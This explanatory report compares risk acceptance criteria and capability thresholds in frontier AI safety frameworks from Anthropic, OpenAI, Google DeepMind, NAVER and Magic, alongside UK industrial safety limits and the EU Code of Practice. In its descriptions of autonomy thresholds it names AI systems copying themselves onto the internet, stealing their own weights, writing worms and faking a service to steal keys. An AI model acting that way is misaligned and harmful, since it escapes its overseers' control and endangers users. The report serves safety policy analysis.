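# Risk acceptance criteria in frontier AI safety frameworks before and after the EU Code of Practice

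## What a risk acceptance criterion is and how it differs from a capability threshold

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will assess and manage the severe risks those models could pose. Typical examples are help with building a biological weapon, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and loss of human control over a model. The first frameworks were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2023 and 2024. Other companies followed, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents against practice in high-risk industries, lists six developers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had committed to publishing a framework and had not published one.

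Companies wrote the early frameworks voluntarily. In the European Union, the AI Act has since imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act sorts models by a crude measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the cutoff in July 2025 was 10^25 operations, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all above it. Developers of models above the cutoff must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models physically and digitally secure. Developers of general-purpose models below it have lighter duties, on transparency and copyright.

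The EU AI Act is vague about how much mitigation is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail in its Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code), published on 10 July 2025. Under the Code, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, apply a safety margin when judging a model against them, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier already reached.

### Risk, tolerance and acceptance

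The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, calls risk a "two-part concept" in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"*: the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, and a measure of that harm. If the hazard is water on a staircase, the risk is how likely somebody is to slip on it and how badly they would be hurt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also define risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. By this definition, the statement "this model could help someone make a pathogen" describes a hazard but not the risk, because it doesn't say how likely or how severe the harm would be.

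Risk tolerance is the greatest risk, in probability and severity of harm, that an organisation will accept. Koessler and colleagues call a limit on the level of estimated risk a "risk threshold", while others call it a "tolerability limit" or "risk tolerance". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation is willing to take on, from a risk threshold, the limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers some action.

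A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when a risk is acceptable, so that people can check a decision to proceed against it. The most familiar kind is a numerical limit, but Koessler and colleagues give several others: a risk may count as acceptable if it is as low as reasonably practicable, if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the people exposed have consented. One of the main arguments for writing the criterion down early is that it makes motivated reasoning harder, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find the remaining risk tolerable.

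A criterion also has to specify which risk it applies to. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains once safeguards are in place. Acceptance decisions normally concern residual risk, since that is the risk people will be exposed to.

AI developers increasingly use a different measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst might calculate it. The analyst takes a scenario, estimates its probability and harm without any language model, mostly from historical frequencies and incident reports, and then estimates them again with the model in attackers' hands. The difference is the marginal risk. (For loss of control over an AI system there is no such baseline, so the method applies somewhat differently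 there.)

Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If a developer compares each release with the last, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows, which the paper likens to a boiling frog. The developer could then truthfully report a negligible marginal risk even though nobody had agreed to the absolute risk.

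### A criterion with numbers

British industrial safety has one of the clearest examples of an acceptance criterion. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which HSE still presents as the description of how it makes decisions, sorts risks into three bands: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For an individual's risk of death, the boundaries are these:

| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
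|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE also has a limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure goes back to a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames and was not derived from first principles. After improvements to the installations and discussion in Parliament, ministers judged their risk to the surrounding population to be just tolerable.

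In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Legally, this means the operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE has no formula for "grossly", but it records a rule of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, the operator may refuse a measure that protects workers only if it costs more than three times what its benefits are worth. For high risks to the public, the factor is ten.

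HSE's advice on building near hazardous sites is an example of using a criterion to decide a case. Suppose a builder applies to put up houses and a primary school near a chemical works. HSE has already drawn three contours around the works, where a person's chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million per year. A dangerous dose would cause severe distress to everyone exposed, send some of them to hospital and kill about 1 per cent, so the contours measure the risk of something milder than death, which is the risk in the table. They show residual risk, because HSE assumes that the operator has already taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

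Suppose a builder proposes houses and a primary school, both in the middle zone, where the risk is between 1 and 10 chances in a million. HSE places ordinary houses at the second of its four sensitivity levels and does not advise against building them in this zone. It places the school at the third level, because children are more vulnerable in an emergency, and advises against building it there. HSE therefore advises against the whole proposal, since one failing part is enough. If the builder moved the school past the 1-in-a-million contour into the outer zone, HSE would not advise against the proposal under the same rule.

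The planning authority makes the final decision and can grant permission against HSE's advice. But the builder, the authority and the parents of future pupils could all have looked up what that advice would be before anyone filed an application.

HSE describes its limits on the risk of death as guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", and concedes that they rarely constrain activities in practice. For example, the death rate in construction in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. A low figure does not always rule out further action either. Gas incidents in the late 1990s killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still stepped up enforcement because unscrupulous landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in danger.

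Other industries have limits of the same form. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

### What a capability threshold leaves open

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or assessment. Early AI frameworks relied on such thresholds. The risk from a model depends largely on its ability, but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, how well the safeguards hold and how prepared society is for an attack.

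A hypothetical case shows the gap. A developer's policy says that once a model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will add a filter that blocks requests for this help. Tests show that a new model can do this. The company adds the filter, as the policy requires, and releases the model.

Now suppose that 200 people a year would seriously try to misuse the model, and that unfiltered help would give each of them an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills at least 50 people. Without the filter, the expected number of extra attacks is

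200 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 a year,

or one in 50 years. If these people get past the filter one time in 200, the figure drops to one in 10,000 years. If they get past it every second time, it is one in 100 years. The developer has followed its policy to the letter in both cases, and the residual risk differs by a factor of 100.

Under HSE's disaster limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the first version of the filter would pass and the second would fail by a factor of 50. This comparison is only an illustration, because the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations. A capability threshold such as "The model has reached level X, so add safeguards" specifies when to act but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

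The 200 people and the 1-in-10,000 chance are made up, and real estimates for rare, novel attacks are highly uncertain. A developer can test what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate the harm that will follow. This is the best argument for capability thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues largely accept it. They also worry that a hard numerical limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

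They also argue that a capability threshold can itself be a type of acceptance criterion, because it sets the conditions for going ahead. The model must either be below the threshold or have adequate safeguards in place. This seems right to a point, but it depends on how the policy defines "adequate". A policy that defines it by how much risk may remain contains a criterion, but if a policy only lists safeguards, readers have to guess what level of risk its writers had in mind, if any.

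Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly observe that capability thresholds do not necessarily replace estimates of risk and can encode a risk tolerance implicitly. An implicit tolerance is hard to check. Ziosi and colleagues argue that it also makes safeguards hard to calibrate, because nothing ties the safeguards to a concrete scenario of harm. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict rather than too lax.

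Proxies can still work well, and exposure limits for workplace chemicals are a good precedent. For many substances, there is too little data to estimate the probability of illness at a given exposure. The method HSE described in 2001 was to find, where the evidence allowed, the highest exposure with no observed adverse effect, then apply uncertainty factors to reach a standard that experts judged to carry minimal risk to workers' health. The resulting limit is expressed as a level of exposure rather than a probability of harm. It works as an acceptance criterion because the people who set it have already worked out how exposure relates to harm and left a margin for error.

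Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same approach for AI. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk would be too much. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit and the safeguards that would bring it back under. After that, the company can rely mainly on capability tests. They recommend using the risk limit to inform the choice of capability level and safeguards, but not to determine it, at least until risk estimates improve.

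They prefer a regulator because they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide what risk society should bear. HSE and the US Federal Aviation Administration do this in their own fields. Under the Code, as CSET points out, each developer still chooses its own level of acceptable risk, but has to choose it before making the decisions that depend on it.

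## The first frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, nearly two years before the Code. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three built on an idea from METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR proposed that a developer describe in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them regularly, and go no further until it has safeguards to match. The companies set different thresholds, and some committed much more firmly than others to acting when a model reached one.

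### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) aimed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at this level might give out information about bioweapons that a search engine wouldn't find, but too unreliably to be much use.

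ASL-3 was the first level at which Anthropic expected a significant risk of catastrophe, and a model could reach it through either its potential for misuse or its autonomy.

For misuse, Anthropic's criterion was whether access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. This covered both chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic had not yet set separate thresholds for them. An appendix explained how it would set them, starting with biology. With outside experts, the company would identify who might attempt which attack, then which abilities would raise the risk "past an unacceptable threshold", and then which tests could detect those abilities. Anthropic warned of disagreement at every step, including over how large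 an increase in risk would matter.

The threshold for autonomy was far more concrete. A model reached it by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. The tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic later reported that it had replaced them within the first year.

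Both thresholds concerned what the model could do without its safeguards. Someone who stole a model could cheaply remove its trained refusals, so Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if extra training costing less than 1 per cent of the original training would bring out the dangerous ability. Safeguards were considered later in the decision, through two sets of measures.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have "containment measures" in place. These mostly protected the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. The measures had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists would steal the weights, and impossible for states to do so without significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including its own staff, Anthropic also needed "deployment measures". The main one was red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help out of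 a model while its protections are switched on. Anthropic expected this to take many dozens of hours per topic. Its overview promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". But the detailed requirement was only that the experts fail to get information that was good enough, and came often enough, to make catastrophic misuse significantly easier.

Anthropic's later statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the company's commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It designed its tests for ASL-3 abilities to trigger somewhat early. If one came back positive during training, Anthropic could continue only if its containment measures were ready. Otherwise, it would stop and investigate. If the test was overcautious,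 the company would write a better one and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay on hold until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It kept one exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it might substantially loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

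In version 1.0, Anthropic addressed AI research only through an early guess that a future ASL-4 might involve a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". Another guess was a system that could cause millions of deaths if the company deployed it without safeguards. Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 properly before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic measured a model's added risk against a world without other advanced AI systems. It explained in a footnote that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. This was a measure of marginal risk, but competitors' releases could not shift its baseline. A model's level could still fall for other reasons, such as improved defences against biological weapons.

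### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. In the first version, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protections it needed, but in version 2.0 it meant only the protections. When a model reached a "Capability Threshold", the company had to upgrade its protections to the corresponding "Required Safeguards". All of Anthropic's models were under the ASL-2 Standard at the time.

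CBRN weapons now had their own threshold, the ability "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". An appendix added that Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The appendix used "obtaining, producing, or deploying" where the main text used "and", so under the appendix's wording a model that helped with only one of these steps could meet the threshold. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain exactly where to set the threshold. It kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes.

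The threshold for AI research was new. A model would reach it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The second condition comes with a calculation. Effective compute is a measure that combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that the leading models' effective compute had grown each year from 2018 to 2024 by a factor of

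4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35.

The last factor was an informal estimate. A model would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened, or looked likely to happen, in one year. Two years of 35-fold annual growth is a factor of 1,225 (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

A model that crossed the CBRN threshold needed both the deployment and security protections of the ASL-3 Standard. For a model that crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic required at least the security protections. It expected to need more, including protection against theft by states and a strong argument that the model would not pursue goals of its own, but it put off the details until its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This checkpoint was roughly the old autonomy threshold,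 which Anthropic had decided did not call for ASL-3 protections but should prompt further work. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to continue assessing them.

Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and show that its safeguards met the required standard. For deployment, the central test was again red-teaming. Attackers with realistic resources had to be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic set no pass mark for this test because it thought the right one would depend on how well it could monitor use and respond to successful attacks. The security standard required protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states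 that specifically targeted Anthropic. The company expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff to meet this standard.

The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The company also consults the Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy.

References to acceptable risk are much more prominent in this version. Anthropic described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels", and intended the Required Safeguards to reduce risk to such levels. It also wanted to specify in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system was "operating within the accepted risk range". It did not give the range or define "acceptable levels" in the glossary. Anthropic wrote only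 that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when drawing up the standards.

Anthropic kept its commitment to pause, but in a different form. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the company could use quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If even that was impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 security protections were in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw or delete a model.

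Another footnote, on competitors, takes the opposite position from the one in version 1.0. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own Required Safeguards, because its models would then add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The capability threshold for weapons still used 2023 as its baseline, but the safeguards could now depend on what competitors did.

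### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December 2023, worked more like a school report. OpenAI graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four "tracked risk categories". Low meant roughly that the model added little to what was already available. In the CBRN category, for example, a low-scoring model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. The other levels, in shortened form, were these:

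| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example more than twice as fast, at key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
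| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets anyone with basic training in the field create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does the full engineering or synthesis without people |
| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing | Is as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
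| Model autonomy | Carries out chains of actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI's example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that could find and confirm a way to halve the computing power needed for a task. The company feared that such a model could set off a runaway process of self-improvement. It called all these levels speculative and expected to refine them. It also committed to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four categories.

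OpenAI gave each model two scores in each risk category. For the pre-mitigation score, it tested the model without safeguards, using the most dangerous versions it knew how to make, including versions trained specifically for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, it ran the same tests on the model with safeguards in place.

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below in every category, and could develop it further only if every score was high or below. If the pre-mitigation score was high in any category, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. If the pre-mitigation score was critical, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

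The rules allowed work that made a model safer to continue even when other development had to stop. Limiting access to trusted parties could also count as a mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still go to a few selected users.

In one example, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI may not deploy it as it is and must protect it from theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. Several teams propose safeguards, and the model scores medium in later tests with them in place. OpenAI releases it after an outside audit confirms the result, assuming the company can find competent auditors.

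A technical team ran the tests and an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee made the decision, which the board could reverse. The company's leadership could also decide without the advisory group, which had no power to delay a decision.

OpenAI based the release decision on the post-mitigation score, which rated the model as users would meet it, with its safeguards working. The scale still described abilities, though, so a post-mitigation score of medium described how much help people could get from the model, not how much harm was likely. OpenAI (2025) still gave the two limits as current in an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

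### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024. The company called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field, then asked what minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The framework had seven of these levels, which the company described as preliminary.

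Two of the levels concerned biology. A model reached the level for amateurs if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, increasing that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means. It reached the level for experts if it could significantly help someone with at least a PhD develop novel threats that "could result in an incident of high severity". The company had not yet set levels for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it was already testing its models for abilities in those areas.

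There were two levels for cyberattacks. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and the other if it could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. For AI research, the lower level was the ability to significantly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher level was the ability to automate the research entirely at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

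Google DeepMind also drew up two lists of mitigations, and numbered the entries by strength. Security ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice such as multi-factor login, to level 4, at which people generally can't reach the weights at all, even by working together, and well-funded attackers would find it difficult to break in. Deployment ran from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0:** the usual safety training and filters against general misuse.
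- **Level 1:** industry-standard safeguards aimed at the particular dangerous ability, with periodic red-teaming.
- **Level 2:** safeguards "aimed at keeping numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount". The company sets a target and releases the model only after it has shown that the safeguards meet it.
- **Level 3:** high confidence that nobody can get at the ability at all. Google DeepMind noted that how to achieve this was still an open research problem.

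Google DeepMind did not say which levels on its two mitigation lists went with which of its seven capability thresholds, and it listed this matching as future work. When a model passed its early warning tests, the company would write a response plan for that case. If a model came near a threshold before suitable mitigations were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise set of tests. Either course was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without "appropriate" security, and that nobody deployed such a model without "appropriate" deployment mitigations.

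*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the document contained no commitments and said that it often used the word "aim" but never "commit". The criticism is fair regarding the missing links between thresholds and mitigations. The sentence about putting work on hold comes close to a commitment, but "or implement additional protocols" gave the company another way to respond. Google DeepMind itself called the framework exploratory and planned to put it into practice by early 2025. In February 2025, it published a second version with a recommended security level for its thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025).

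### A pathogen case under the three frameworks

A variation on the earlier hypothetical case shows how these rules would have worked. In late 2024, a developer trains a model that, without safeguards, can guide an engineering graduate with one introductory biology course through making a known, dangerous pathogen. The graduate could not have done this with the internet of 2023. The developer adds a filter, which, as in the earlier case, might let a determined user through one time in 200 or one time in two.

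Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, the model would have needed to meet both the deployment and security parts of the ASL-3 Standard because it had crossed the CBRN threshold. A filter that failed half the time could not have passed, since attackers would consistently have got what they wanted. If it failed one time in 200, the result was less clear. Experts who tried for dozens of hours would probably have made several hundred attempts and got a few useful answers. Anthropic would have had to judge whether that was "consistent", taking into account how quickly it could find and fix the weakness. The model's weights also had to be protected from theft by non-state attackers, or covered by an interim measure that was just as good. Finally, Anthropic had to check the model against the ASL-4 thresholds, which it would first have had to write.

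Version 1.0 would have had much the same result if Anthropic had judged that the model substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. But the company could have had to stop earlier, because if a test during training came back positive, it would have had to halt the run unless the security measures were ready.

OpenAI would have scored the model high on CBRN before mitigation, because it helps someone with basic training create a threat. That score triggers tighter security. OpenAI then repeats the tests with the filter on. If people still get past the filter half the time, the score presumably stays high, and OpenAI can't release the model but can keep developing it. With the better filter, the score would probably drop to medium or low, and OpenAI could release the model. The definitions don't say how often people have to get past the filter for the score to stay high, so this too is a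 matter of judgement. OpenAI could also have offered the model only to trusted users, such as vetted biologists.

At Google DeepMind, the model has reached the biology level for amateurs, so the company has to write a response plan. If the plan applies deployment level 1, the company would need safeguards aimed at this ability and periodic red-teaming, but the safeguards wouldn't have to achieve any particular result before release. At level 2, it would have to set a target for incidents and show that the filter meets it before release. Google DeepMind had no rule for deciding whether either filter was "appropriate", though it's hard to see how one that fails half the time could be.

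The outcome also depends on whom the model helps, and with what:

| What the model makes possible | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI, before mitigation | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert makes a known pathogen | Below the threshold | Medium | Below both biology levels |
| A person with basic training makes a known pathogen | Threshold reached | High | Amateur level reached |
| An expert develops a novel pathogen | Below the threshold | High, or critical if the pathogen is highly dangerous | Expert level reached, if it could cause a severe incident |

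The companies agree on the first two rows but not on the third. Anthropic's 2024 threshold covered only help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so a model that helped a virologist design something new would not have crossed it. Anthropic's 2023 wording was broader. It included "enabling new methods of attack" and could have covered that model. In March 2025, Anthropic partly addressed this difference by adding a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes.

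The first row describes a real case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models as medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI's rule allowed deployment at that score. By early 2025, OpenAI described models such as deep research, before mitigation, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a capability that would have moved them to the second row.

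### How many frameworks there were before 2025

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted four published frameworks in October 2024, when 16 companies had committed to publishing one. The fourth framework came from Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for writing code.

Buhl and colleagues left NAVER, the South Korean internet company, out of their count of existing frameworks. NAVER had unveiled its AI Safety Framework four months earlier, on 17 June 2024, according to a news agency report in Lokmat Times (2024). The English text followed in August, and METR included the framework in its March 2025 list of twelve published policies. Buhl and colleagues may have left it out because they described existing frameworks as documents that set capability thresholds, and METR found none in NAVER's.

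NAVER's decision rule was a grid. NAVER (2024) asked whether a system served a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safety guardrails was low or high:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

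NAVER's example of a special use was making biochemical weapons. The general-purpose model in the pathogen case would probably belong in the top right box, so the company would have held it back until guardrails had "sufficiently mitigated" the risk. For the risk of people losing control of AI systems, NAVER set a schedule of assessments but no capability level that would trigger a particular decision.

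Magic described dangerous levels of ability, which according to METR covered cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and potentially help with biological weapons. Magic called these levels illustrative and committed to developing detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. It also relied more heavily on numerical benchmark scores than most developers. In METR's comparison, the three larger developers had conditions for halting both development and deployment, while Magic had them only for development and NAVER only for deployment.

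METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes five developers that published a framework before 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and NAVER. The other seven policies on its list, from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, date from early 2025. The index does not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices as a safety framework, and it lists Samsung's framework for on-device AI separately. OpenAI labelled its framework a beta, and a NAVER team leader later described NAVER's the same way, Edaily reported. For this period, "most frameworks" means at least three of the five. Only four of them had capability thresholds.

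## From the Seoul pledge to the EU Code, May 2024 to July 2025

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind announced its framework, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them, as well as Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to METR.

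*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It would continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judged that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no safeguard could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model.

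This is recognisably a promise to write risk acceptance criteria, almost fourteen months before the Code. But the pledge was vague about what a threshold was. A company could define one using model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, as long as it was possible to check whether a model had crossed it. If a company chose a capability as its threshold, it's unclear what it would mean for residual risk to stay "below" it, because safeguards don't make the underlying model less capable. The company would need a separate rule for when its safeguards were good enough, and the pledge included no guidance on how to write one.

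The pledge was also voluntary, and the companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who later helped lead the drafting of the Code, welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the EU announced in Seoul that they would define thresholds before the summit in France. A month before that summit, the Future Society, a non-profit, was still asking for concrete thresholds.

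### Proposals for where to draw the line

Researchers mostly agreed that society needed a limit on risk. They disagreed about how directly it should govern a company's decisions.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung published *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* the month after the Seoul pledge. They wanted a limit on risk to help set the capability thresholds that would guide most decisions.

According to Raman and colleagues, they also argued that a limit has to be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. A probability limit therefore means little unless the developer specifies which scenarios and what period it covers. For example, if a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year applies to one kind of attack and there are ten equally likely kinds, the total risk could reach about 1 in 100 a year. A limit of 1 in 1,000 a month allows roughly twelve times as much risk as the same figure per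 year.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gave the risk limit a more direct role. Under this proposal, a developer first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. If it can't quantify the severity, it can describe a scenario and quantify only the probability. To illustrate the form such a limit could take, the paper uses a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would be very lax by the standards of other dangerous industries.

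The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A "key risk indicator" is a proxy for the danger, usually the model's performance on a set of tasks. A "key control indicator" is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past them. When a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, the developer stops development until they can.

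Once the developer has fixed two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold), its risk model determines the third. The earlier hypothetical case about a filter shows how this works. Without the filter, the expected number of extra attacks was 0.02 a year. If the developer's tolerance is 1 in 5,000 a year, the largest share of would-be attackers who may get past the filter is

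(1/5,000) ÷ 0.02 = 0.01,

or one in 100. If a more capable model doubled each person's chance of success, the filter could let through only one in 200.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example from cybersecurity. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain a certain level of security to keep the annual chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. They admit that current methods make it hard to link scores and security levels to risk in this way. One improvement would be to ask experts which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal group became ten percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. As of early 2025, they knew of no developer that had explicitly stated its risk tolerance in this form.

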